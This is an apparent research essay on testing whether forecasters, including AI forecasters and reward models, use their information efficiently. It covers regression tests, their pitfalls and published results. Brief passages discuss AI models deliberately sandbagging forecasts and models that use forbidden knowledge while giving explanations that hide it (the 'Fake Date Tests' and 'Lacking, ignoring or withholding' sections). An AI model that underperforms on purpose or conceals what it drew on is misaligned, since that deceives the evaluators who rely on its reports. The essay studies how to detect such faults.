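At the 5% level, an efficient forecaster should fail one test in twenty. In practice it may fail much more often, and adding questions can make this worse because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to flaws in its design. One cause is a penalty that is larger for errors in one direction than in the other, but a forecaster with no such penalty can also fail too often.

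### Learning from a single history

Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability of heads for a coin of unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. The best first forecast is 50%, and after that it is the number of heads so far plus 1, divided by the number of tosses so far plus 2. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, these forecasts are about 11 points too low on average over the first 20 tosses, even though they are the best possible with the information available. The equation E[(Y − f)g] = 0 still holds, but it averages over all the coins the forecaster might have received, and the tester sees only one of them.

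Economists have only one history of interest rates, so the same thing can happen to them. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, argue that it explains much of the apparent irrationality of professional forecasters. In their model, the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills is the sum of two parts:

yₜ = μₜ + xₜ.

The first part, μ, follows a random walk, so shocks to it are permanent. The second, x, keeps only a share ρ of its value from one quarter to the next, so shocks to it fade. A forecaster who knew both parts would predict μₜ + ρʰxₜ for the rate h quarters ahead. The simulated forecasters do not know either part, ρ, or the share γ of the shocks' variance that is permanent. They use Bayes' rule to learn about all of these from the data.

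The simulated forecasters start in 1951 believing that ρ is about 0.76 and γ about 0.09, so they expect most changes in interest rates to fade within months. Rates instead rose for three decades and then fell for almost four. The table uses figures from the working paper by Farmer and colleagues to compare the simulated forecasters with the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1981 to 2019.

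| Measure | Professionals | Simulated learners |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, four quarters ahead (percentage points) | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| Slope of error on previous error, one quarter ahead | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Mincer-Zarnowitz slope, four quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Slope of error on revision, three quarters ahead | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The learners fail the tests much as the professionals do, even though they use their data perfectly. However, Farmer and colleagues chose the learners' starting beliefs by searching for ones that reproduced the professionals' errors. They defend these beliefs as reasonable for 1951, since the yield on long-term British government debt had not risen above 6% in more than two centuries of records. Much more open-minded starting beliefs would have produced almost the same accuracy. The study therefore shows that competent forecasters could have made these errors,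 but not that the professionals made them for the same reason.

The direction of the errors depends on the learners' starting beliefs. In 500 simulated histories, learners who began by expecting too little persistence had an average error-on-revision slope of 0.41 for forecasts three quarters ahead, which looks like underreaction. In another set of simulations, learners who began by expecting too much persistence had a slope of −0.53, which looks like overreaction. When the starting beliefs were centred on the truth, the slope was 0.01. Learning was so slow that after almost 70 years the first group's estimates were still well below the true values.

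Farmer and colleagues note that people learn much faster about things that are less persistent or follow a regular pattern. Predictable errors are therefore stronger evidence of withholding or ignoring information when an AI forecaster has seen thousands of similar short-term questions than when it predicts interest rates.

The tester can avoid this problem by predicting errors using only data available at the time. At each date, the tester estimates the regression from outcomes already known, uses it to correct the next forecast, and checks whether the corrections reduce the squared error. Clements corrected growth forecasts this way. Farmer and colleagues report that Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its new forecasts worse, even though those revisions predict errors in the usual regression.

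The split-sample search needs the same precaution. If the tester randomly divides questions from the same period, the auditor can learn from one half what nobody knew until the period was over. The first part should contain earlier questions, whose answers the forecaster could have known when it made the forecasts in the second part.

### Breaks and rare events

A relationship can also change without warning. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* splits a record of inflation forecasts into three periods. The slope of the error on the revision was 1.117 in the 1970s, with a standard error of 0.595, and 0.072 over the 160 calmer quarters that followed, with a standard error of 0.139. It was positive again in the last period, which had only eight observations. Someone who pooled all the data might conclude that forecasters habitually underreact, even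 though most of the evidence for this comes from periods of unusual inflation.

Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, also found that individual forecasters' slopes were unstable. This instability was inconsistent with three versions of rational expectations and with five behavioural theories. Testers should therefore estimate the slope separately for each period before describing it as a trait of the forecaster.

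Rare events can make the test wrongly reject a forecaster even when nothing changes. Suppose an honest forecaster correctly gives a 2% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens. If none does, every error is exactly −0.02, so the errors have no variance and the usual standard error is zero. Robust standard errors don't help, because they are also calculated from the observed errors. The test then rejects efficiency with apparent certainty.

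The tester can avoid this by calculating the variance from the forecasts themselves. If the 2% forecasts are correct, each error has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98, and the standard error of the average is 0.0198. An average error of −0.02 is then only about one standard error from zero.

### Shared shocks and overlapping forecasts

Correlation between questions reduces the power of a test that accounts for it. If the tester ignores the correlation, it causes false accusations instead. In the earlier example, where questions come in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.2 and a shared flag, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one calculated for independent questions. A test at the nominal 5% level then rejects an efficient forecaster about 24% of the time.

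Overlapping forecasts can be worse because their errors are correlated. For monthly forecasts of inflation over the next year, the variance of the average error over a long record is about twelve times what it would be with independent errors. A tester who doesn't allow for this will find bias in an unbiased forecaster about 57% of the time.

Unlike most earlier studies, Keane and Runkle's *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts* (1990) did not reject rationality. They credit four differences: their standard errors allowed different forecasters' errors to be correlated, they used individual forecasts instead of averages, they compared these with the first published data, and their professional forecasters had economic incentives to be accurate. The result doesn't show that all forecasters are rational, since Bordalo and colleagues later found predictable errors in individual forecasts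 of many series.

Another remedy is to remove the overlap. Zarnowitz tested forecasts of the change in each quarter instead of the total change over one or more quarters, because the totals include some of the same quarters.

### Predictors that change slowly

Mankiw and Shapiro (1985), in *Do We Reject Too Often?*, found that standard tests reject true models too often when the variables are highly persistent. Interest rates are an example, since a high rate one quarter is usually followed by a high rate the next.

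The test can wrongly accuse an honest, competent predictor when surprises also affect later values of the variable used to predict its errors. Suppose a tester uses the current interest rate to predict errors in forecasts of the next one. An unexpected rise produces a positive error and then keeps the rate high for years, which raises the sample average. The rate before the rise is low compared with that average, so the regression finds that low rates precede positive errors, although nobody could have used this pattern at the time.

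*Over-rejections in rational expectations models* (Campbell and Dufour, 1991) measured the effect in simulations with 100 observations and unpredictable errors. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejected efficiency 5.2% of the time when the errors did not affect the variable used to predict them. When the errors had a correlation of 0.9 with the shocks to that variable, the test wrongly rejected efficiency 8.1% of the time if the variable kept 90% of its value each period, and 18.4% of the time if it kept 99%.

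Their remedy compares the predictor at each date with its median up to that date, which later surprises cannot affect. The tester multiplies each error by this difference and counts the positive products. About half should be positive if the forecaster is efficient. In the hardest case, this test wrongly rejected efficiency only 3.6% of the time, and it detected a real effect more often than the standard test did with corrected critical values. But it requires positive and negative errors to be equally likely, so it doesn't suit probability forecasts.

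The same problem probably affects the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, because forecasts of a persistent series are persistent too. In the simulations by Farmer and colleagues, even learners whose starting beliefs were centred on the truth had an average slope of only 0.83 for forecasts made four quarters ahead. If interest rates behave as they do in that model, the professionals' slope of 0.86 is not evidence of inefficiency. The problem matters when a tester asks about the same interest rate every month, but it matters little when the tester asks many unrelated questions at about the same time.

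### Outcomes that change or are wrong

Statistical offices keep revising their figures, so a forecaster can also look bad because of which version the test uses. Zarnowitz used revised figures, and acknowledged that this requires forecasters to predict the revisions as well as the economy. Keane and Runkle used the first published figures to avoid this problem. But original figures can be hard to find. Paleka and colleagues point out that many databases no longer contain the earnings that the energy company Enron first reported for 1998 to 2001, because the company drastically changed them in 2002.

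Yes-or-no questions can simply have the wrong answer on record. If a share e of the answers is reversed at random, events with a true probability p appear to happen with probability

e + (1 − 2e)p.

If 5% of the answers used for scoring are wrong, events that an honest forecaster gives a 90% chance appear to happen 86% of the time, and those given a 10% chance appear to happen 14% of the time. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 0.9, so the forecaster looks overconfident.

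Testers should decide in advance which source settles each question, and then recheck a random sample of the answers. Rechecking only the worst misses would bias the test in the forecaster's favour, because it would correct the mistakes that hurt the forecaster and leave the ones that helped.

### Noise in the stated forecast

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a forecast of 60% one time and 68% the next. People are inconsistent too. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, estimate that noise accounts for 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error.

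To see what noise does to the regression of the error on the revision, suppose the efficient forecasts are m₁ and m₂, but the predictor reports

f₁ = m₁ + n₁ and f₂ = m₂ + n₂.

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent of everything else and each has variance s². The true revision, m₂ − m₁, has variance v. The error and the reported revision are then

Y − f₂ = (Y − m₂) − n₂,

f₂ − f₁ = (m₂ − m₁) + n₂ − n₁.

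The only thing they share is n₂, which has opposite signs in the two lines, so their covariance is −s². The variance of the reported revision is v + 2s², and the slope is

β = −s²/(v + 2s²).

If the true revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 5 points, the slope is −25/150, or about −0.17. When there is no news, the true revisions are zero and the slope is −0.5, whatever the amount of noise. A tester would then conclude that the predictor overreacts to news, even though it received none. *Noise in Expectations* (2024) found that noise in stock analysts' forecasts increases with the forecast horizon, and that this increase alone can reverse the sign of the slope at long horizons.

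Noise has a similar effect when a tester regresses updates on prior beliefs. The noise n₁ raises the reported prior and lowers the update by the same amount. If the true priors have variance V across questions, an otherwise efficient predictor has a slope of

β = −s²/(V + s²).

With a standard deviation of 20 points for the priors and 10 for the noise, this is −0.2. The predictor's beliefs seem to move back towards the middle only because the extreme reports contained more noise.

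The same bias can hide a real fault. In the earlier example of belief entrenchment, this much noise would change the slope from about 0.17 to about −0.06, so the tester would see slight movement towards the middle instead of entrenchment. But independent noise cannot explain a positive slope in either regression.

Averaging repeated answers to the same prompt reduces the problem. With ten answers at each stage, the slope of −0.17 shrinks to −0.02. A tester can remove the bias completely by asking for the second forecast twice, in separate sessions, and using one answer to calculate the revision and the other to calculate the error. The two sides of the regression then have no noise in common, and an otherwise efficient predictor has a slope of zero. For the regression on prior beliefs, the tester can ask for the first forecast twice instead. Repeating a question is easy with a language model,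 though economists can't do it with old surveys.

### Questions chosen because of their answers

If an honest forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens, the forecast is 30 points too low in hindsight. An investigator who looks only at events that happened will therefore always find underestimates. People make this mistake when they start from a list of disasters and ask why an AI system did not give them higher probabilities.

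Milder selection has a smaller effect. Suppose events that happened are twice as likely to enter the test as events that did not. Events with a true probability of 70% will then seem to happen 82% of the time, and those with a true probability of 30% will seem to happen 46% of the time.

The test can easily accuse an honest, competent predictor when researchers write questions after the fact. Paleka and colleagues explain that news reports tend to cover things that happened, so questions based on them are biased toward those events. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts. An auditor trained on these questions could learn the same shortcuts and predict the errors of a forecaster that had used all its evidence properly.

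Long deadlines create a less obvious form of selection. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects resolved questions, including some that ask whether an event will happen by 2035. Those must have resolved yes, unless the event had become impossible. Paleka and colleagues examined two datasets and found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one and 10% in the other could be answered just from knowing that they had already resolved. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test. Choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers avoids the other forms of selection too.

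### Averages of efficient forecasters

In the example with a poll (A) and fundraising figures (B), suppose one forecaster sees only the poll and another sees only the fundraising figures. Their best forecasts are 0.5 + 0.2A and 0.5 + 0.2B, and each is efficient given what that forecaster knows. Their average is

0.5 + 0.1A + 0.1B,

while the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2A + 0.2B. The average moves only half as far from 50% as it should, so its Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 2. If both forecasters started at 50%, the slope of the error on the revision is 1. The average looks sluggish because each piece of evidence reached only half the forecasters.

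Averaging does not explain every case of apparent underreaction. When Farmer and colleagues regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions for Treasury bill rates three quarters ahead, they found a slope of 0.62 for the average forecast and still found 0.29 when they pooled individual forecasts. Broer and Kohlhas note that underreaction in an average is consistent with many theories of individual expectations, both rational and behavioural.

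Running the regressions on individual forecasters avoids the problem. Testers can still average repeated answers from one model to reduce noise if every session had the same information.

### Models that already know the outcome

Testers often ask language models to "forecast" past events because the answers are available immediately, but the model may have learned those answers in training. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) shows that such a test measures forecasting performance only if the test data do not overlap with the model's training data.

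Knowing the outcome can hide inefficiency. Suppose a model ignores the fundraising figures, but a vague memory of each result moves its forecast halfway to the actual outcome. This halves all its errors, so the slope of the errors on B falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If its memory were perfect, there would be no errors to test.

Memory of the outcomes can also make a good forecaster look inefficient. If a model uses both A and B correctly and a vague memory again moves its forecasts halfway to the outcomes, its Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is about 1.35. The forecasts look too close to the average, as they would if the model were hedging. If a model remembers the outcomes perfectly but obeys an instruction to ignore them, its errors are completely predictable from what it knows. It is literally withholding information, but only because the tester told it to.

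In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) examined whether models can follow such an instruction. They gave three language models the latest US interest rate, inflation and growth figures for a past date, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. The prompt told the models to use no other knowledge from the three years before that date or from any later time. A second prompt contained the same figures and instruction, but gave the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make the same forecasts in both cases, since the figures are the only recent information it may use.

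The researchers did this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 answers to each prompt. All three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for all three economic variables, even after a strict correction for multiple tests. The differences were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and 2020 pandemic. When the models saw figures from November 2008 with the real date, they usually recognized the start of a recession, and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than they did for 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a plausible economic argument without mentioning any forbidden event, so a tester who read only its explanation might have suspected nothing.

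This doesn't prove that the models used the outcomes themselves. In the answers the researchers read, most of the forbidden knowledge concerned events before the forecast date. They found a clearer case in a second test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. There, a forecast dated August 2008 cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. A model might also respond to the date itself. When Eliseev and Seleznev varied only future dates, the forecasts sometimes changed, but usually by much less than they did between the real and fake dates. The researchers caution that passing the test wouldn't prove there was no leakage either.

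The safest remedy is to ask about events after the model's release, since its stated training cutoff is less reliable. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could describe a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November 2023 when the prompt gave a later cutoff, although it may have guessed the date from earlier reports. Search tools can also leak information, even when the tester restricts the dates. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. If the model can search, the tester should record its forecasts before the outcomes are known.

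## What have the tests found in AI forecasters?

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. In preliminary results on questions generated from public data, such as share prices and economic statistics, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

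The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving but are compared with an unchanged human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest here because its business is superforecasting, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

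Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Wilson reports that its team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 points in summer 2026. The four best individual forecasters that summer were still human. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another competition, the Metaculus Cup, in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those systems. Most of the leading systems are specialized. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

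An accurate forecaster can still fail to use information it has. Dominus found that by August 2026, 442 ForecastBench entries had scored worse on market questions than the market price they were given. An efficient forecaster that knows the price should do at least as well as the price on average, because it could simply report that price. Researchers have looked for more specific faults in several ways, though often in models much older than those that now lead the rankings.

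### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

He and colleagues regressed belief updates on prior beliefs for six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models considered forecasting questions, opinions from the forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. They either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated with a copy of themselves. They had no system prompt, one telling them to question their opinion, or one telling them to argue only for their existing view.

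In 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings, the slope was positive, which indicates belief entrenchment. The table shows the published slopes averaged over the six models.

| Subject | No system prompt | Told to question its opinion | Told to argue one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

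The average slope for forecasting is 0.037, which means that if a model's beliefs about two questions are 50 points apart, they will be about 52 points apart after the next step of reasoning. If the slope stayed the same, five steps would widen the gap to 60 points. Debate seemed to prevent this widening in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was statistically significant.

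A model with a positive slope may have started out too cautious or ended up too confident, and only outcomes can distinguish the two. He and colleagues found that forecasting settings with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the models ended up too confident. They found no such link in paper review. The forecasts were also poor by current standards. The typical Brier score was just under 0.25 at a slope of zero, hardly better than always saying 50%, and worse than that at a slope of 0.04.

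The beliefs in the regression came from GPT-4o, which read the reasoning as an outside observer and gave its own probability after each step. Its ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other judges, including two people. New random noise in each rating would push the slope down, as the previous section showed. If GPT-4o rated every step of one question too high, that would only shrink the slope towards zero. Neither error can explain the positive slopes, so the real hardening may be stronger than measured.

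But another flaw in the ratings could create a positive slope. GPT-4o received all the steps at once, with an instruction to rate each using only that step and the earlier ones. Suppose the true belief b changes by an unpredictable amount Δ, but the judge has glimpsed what comes next and includes a share w of the change in its first rating. The rated prior is then b + wΔ, the rated update is (1 − w)Δ, and the slope is

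β = w(1 − w)Var(Δ) / (Var(b) + w²Var(Δ)).

If the standard deviation is 20 points for b and 10 points for Δ, and w is 0.2, the slope is 0.04, about the same as the forecasting average. Testers could rule this out by showing the judge one step at a time.

In paper review, the prompt for one-sided arguments was supposed to cause hardening, but the average slope was about zero, and three of the six models had negative slopes. One possible reason is that the first rating was the opinion of the judge, GPT-4o, before it read any reasoning. If the other model disagreed and argued hard for its view, it would move the judge away from that rating, which makes the slope negative.

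### Probabilities that are too cautious

*AIA Forecaster*, a paper from a research lab at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that language models hedge, for example by saying 60% when the true probability is about 85%. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings causes this, and they found that changing the prompt did little to stop it.

They corrected the hedging after the fact with Platt scaling, which in their version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and one of 80% becomes 92%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

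The improvement is evidence of predictable errors, even though the team ran no efficiency regression to find it. Let g be the amount that the correction adds to a forecast f. Anyone who knows f can calculate g, so for an efficient forecast E[(Y − f)g] would be exactly zero, apart from chance. But since adding g lowered the mean squared error by 0.0064,

E[(Y − f)g] = (0.0064 + E[g²])/2,

which is greater than zero. The team took the constant from earlier research instead of fitting it to these questions, so the gain does not come from hindsight. When they estimated the constant from a different set of questions, the score still improved, to 0.1104.

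Hedging may be only part of the explanation. The system averages forecasts from ten agents that each do their own searches, and such an average can be too close to 50% even if no agent hedges. The median forecasts of human superforecasters, who weren't trained on human ratings, needed almost the same correction, with a best constant of 1.72 compared with √3 ≈ 1.73. A Mincer-Zarnowitz regression on each agent's forecasts would show how much the agents themselves hedge.

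### What market prices add

The same team ran a version of the encompassing regression. They predicted the outcomes with a weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price, and chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | 1,610 questions from liquid markets | 76 ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the system | 0.126 | 0.075 |
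| Brier score of the market price | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Brier score of the combination | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the system | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| Weight on the price | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) |

In the liquid markets, the price and the system's forecasts each reflected information that the other missed or misused. The price predicted the system's errors, which is unsurprising because the price was more accurate. But the system's forecasts also predicted the price's errors, even though traders had money at stake. The team asked about each of 322 markets at five dates, and all five questions about a market share one outcome, so the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests.

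On the ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.075 with the price in its prompt and 0.085 without it (lower is better). Combining the forecasts it made from that prompt with the price made them slightly worse, so the system seems to have already used the price well. Many other entries would have scored better by copying the price. With only 76 questions, though, the confidence interval for the best weight on the price still includes values above one half.

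These tests used past events, so the system's searches could have revealed the outcomes. The team estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every result their detector flagged raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. They also tested the system on open markets. On the 64 that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but that difference is too small to be conclusive with so few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a comparison of 11 analyses, credits this team with the best work on the subject but concludes that no one claiming parity with superforecasters has yet ruled out leaks and chance.

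### Reactions to news

An efficient forecaster responds fully to news as soon as it arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) paired 203 Metaculus questions with later news articles, for a total of 1,613 pairs. Language models gave a probability for each question without the article and again with a short excerpt from it. The paper compared the change in the models' probabilities with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

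The six small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) usually changed their forecasts less than the crowd did. Even the best agreed with the crowd only 35% of the time on whether the probability should go up, go down or stay about the same. One model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time when the researchers asked for the direction outright, up from 34% when they inferred the direction from its two probabilities. Adding all the earlier articles did not help, and it made the two larger reasoning models worse.

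The crowd's forecast is a questionable standard here. Its members could have read many reports between the two dates, while the models saw only one excerpt, so the right response to the excerpt may have been smaller than the crowd's total change. The models also gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which hides changes of a few percentage points.

Using outcomes would avoid the problem with the crowd, but 203 questions are too few. Suppose the right revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points and a model moves halfway. Its revisions then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the slope of the error on the revision is 1. With an error variance of 0.20, the formula for 80% power gives

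N = 7.84 × 0.20/0.05² ≈ 630 independent questions.

### Trends that last too long

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the best forecast and don't have to wait for outcomes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) used series in which each value keeps a share ρ of the previous value's distance from the average, plus random noise. They made 100 series for each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1. They showed each model a chart of the first 40 values, collected its forecasts, and then extended the chart one value at a time.

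For someone who knows ρ, the best forecast s periods ahead moves by ρˢ for each unit of the latest value. The researchers regressed the models' forecasts on the latest value to find ρ̂, the persistence that the forecasts implied. The slope of the forecast errors on the latest value is then

ρˢ − ρ̂ˢ,

which is negative if a model expects departures to last too long.

When forecasting one period ahead, the three large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came close to the true persistence of the series. Smaller models from the same families, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, overestimated persistence, especially when the true value was low, as people do in this experiment. The large models also overestimated it when forecasting five periods ahead. Telling them what kind of formula had produced the series made their one-period forecasts more biased, although the same information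 did not affect people's forecasts.

The researchers' measure of persistence exaggerates some errors in forecasts five periods ahead. If ρ is 0, the best forecast ignores the latest value. A model whose forecasts moved by 0.01 for each unit change in the latest value would be almost perfect, but its implied persistence would be the fifth root of 0.01, or about 0.40. When ρ is 0.8, the same error of 0.01 changes the implied persistence only from 0.80 to 0.805. This may partly explain why the bias looked largest for low values of ρ. Testers should also report the slope of the errors.

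Learning from only 40 values also creates some apparent bias. A forecaster with no strong initial belief about ρ will tend to overestimate it when it is low, but should offset this by underestimating it when it is high.

### Estimates of the economy in real time

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, asked four models with web search to estimate 16 American economic statistics every hour before their official releases, which ran from December 2025 to May 2026. When the researchers weighted each statistic by its usual effect on share prices, GPT-5 tied with the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg.

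The hourly record shows when a model reacted. GPT-5's estimate of annual inflation in March 2026 was about 2.7% until 8 April, then jumped to about 3% within hours, as a report on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting came out. An efficient forecast should jump like this when there is important news. But the researchers picked this case as an illustration, and a Nordhaus regression on all the revisions would be a better test.

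In July and August 2026, researchers compared how well several agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast economic figures. They defined a surprise as the difference between the released figure and the economists' consensus, divided by its usual size. The actual surprises averaged 0.62. An agent with a plain prompt predicted surprises averaging 0.97 and got the direction right only 38% of the time. A team of agents that included an independent checker predicted surprises averaging 0.26 and got the direction right 54% of the time. The team scored slightly better than the consensus, while the agent with the plain prompt scored worse.

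The single agent's estimates strayed too far from the consensus, but this shows inefficiency only if the agent knew the consensus. Let p be the surprise it predicted and s the actual one. For an efficient forecaster who knows the consensus, E[s | p] = p, and therefore

E|p| ≤ E|s|.

The agent's predicted surprises should not be larger on average than the actual ones, but they averaged 0.97, compared with 0.62 for the actual surprises. If the agent did not know the consensus, its estimates may have differed simply because it knew less than the economists. Zhao and colleagues found no evidence that the agents in their main evaluation copied the consensus, but this does not establish whether the agents had seen it. A record of the agent's searches would help. The sample is also small, since two months of mostly monthly statistics provide only a few dozen releases.

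### Losses that follow false memories

Bhaskara and colleagues studied newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and linked worse forecasts to false memories of similar past events. They regressed forecasting loss on recall of the ten most similar events. Each additional event that a model misremembered, instead of recalling partly correctly, was associated with a 0.02 increase in loss. Recall of unrelated events did not show the same relationship with loss, which suggests that the pattern depends on knowledge of the subject.

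This regression predicts the size of the errors instead of their direction, so it does not test efficiency. Even an efficient forecaster's losses are partly predictable, because some questions are harder than others. Bhaskara and colleagues removed differences in difficulty by comparing models on the same question. But a model with less information about a subject will still have larger losses, even if it uses that information perfectly.

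Researchers could test efficiency by checking whether a model's forecasts lean towards its false memories. Suppose a model wrongly remembers that a government survived a confidence vote. If it then overestimates the probability that the government will survive the next one, its errors are predictable from something it believed when it made the forecast. A model that correctly discounted its unreliable memories would show no such pattern on average.

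### Lacking, ignoring or withholding?

The ForecastBench entries that scored worse than the market price had that price in their prompts. The models that read news excerpts or charts also had the information they needed. Unless they performed badly on purpose, all of these forecasters ignored information, in the broad sense of failing to use it. The small model that judged the direction of news better when asked outright seems to have understood more than its probabilities showed. The models that expected too much persistence may have been unable to do better.

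Missing information more naturally explains the losses that went with failures of memory. It could also explain why the market price improved the AIA system's forecasts in liquid markets, and why the agent's economic estimates were so far from the consensus. Whether it does depends on whether the AIA system had seen the market price and whether the agent had seen the consensus.

Hedging is harder to classify. A forecaster always knows its own forecast, so a single agent that hedges has the information needed to correct it. If training rewarded caution, a model might effectively expect an event with 85% probability but report 60%, leaving out part of what it knows. Platt scaling would improve its score whether it hedged deliberately, out of a trained habit, or because it misjudged the evidence.

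None of these studies tested a forecaster known to be sandbagging. The closest test came from He and colleagues, who prompted models to argue one side and leave out any hint of the opposing view. The prompt doubled the average slope in forecasting, barely changed it on ChangeMyView and removed it in paper review. But the instruction applied to the models' arguments, not their forecasts, so these results don't establish how well an efficiency regression would detect a model that deliberately left a known fact out of a forecast.

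## What can the tests show about reward models?

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label recording which one a person or another judge chose. The model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the predicted probability that the first answer wins is

p = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. As with the Brier score, the best report under this loss is the true probability, so an efficient reward model's errors should be unpredictable.

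### The pairwise error regression

Let Y be 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. The tester regresses the error, Y − p, on differences between the two answers, such as differences in length, formatting or correctness:

Y − p = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + u.

Both coefficients should be zero. The regression has no intercept because the order of the answers is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses the sign of the error and of every difference, so the coefficients stay the same. If longer answers win more often than the model predicts, the coefficient on length is positive, and the model could lower its loss by adding a small bonus for length.

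Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer is longer in half of them. The reward model gives an answer one point for being correct and one point for being longer. People choose as if correctness were worth 1.5 points and length 0.5.

| | Model's probability for the correct answer | Share of people who chose it | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
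| Correct answer is longer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Correct answer is shorter | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Put the correct answer first in every pair, so that d₁ (correctness) is always 1, and let d₂ (length) be 1 if the correct answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The regression gives

Y − p = 0.115d₁ − 0.115d₂,

with standard errors of about 0.012. The model gives correctness too little weight and length too much.

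A calibration test would miss this. If the answers appear in random order, the first answer wins 88% of the time when the model gives it an 88% chance, and 50% of the time when the model gives it a 50% chance.

### Scores partway through an answer

A reward model built on a language model produces a number after every token (a word or part of a word), but developers normally use only the last one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained models whose earlier numbers also mean something. If rₖ is the score after k tokens and r_K is the final score, the aim is

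rₖ = E[r_K | the prompt and the first k tokens].

This is the martingale property applied to scores. Nikulkov added two terms to the usual loss. The first penalizes the squared difference between each score and the final score, and the second penalizes the squared difference between each score and the next one. In both terms, training treats the later score as a fixed target and moves only the earlier one. If both scores could move, the second term would push each score toward the midpoint between the previous score and the expected next one. Each upward step would then be followed, on average, by another of the same size, the kind of drift Nordhaus found in human forecasts.

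Nikulkov tested how often the models could pick the preferred answer after reading only the first half of each. For a reward model based on Qwen3 32B, accuracy rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to 88.9%, while accuracy on full answers hardly changed (93.5% and 93.6%). For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, mid-answer accuracy rose from 48.0% to 63.5%. The low figures for ordinary training don't show that the models were ignoring the text, because ordinary training doesn't train mid-answer scores to predict anything.

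Nikulkov then checked whether the new scores were conditional expectations, separating the answers that people had preferred from those they had rejected. For conditional expectations, the average difference between the final and current scores should be zero. Instead, the early scores were too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones, although this bias shrank as the answers went on. The squared error fell as the model read more, as it should, but it did not reach zero because the token that ends an answer often causes a jump in the score.

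The third check tested efficiency by correlating the current score with the remaining change, r_K − rₖ. The correlation should be zero, but it was positive. Nikulkov concludes that the model "isn't using the information in the input to the full extent".

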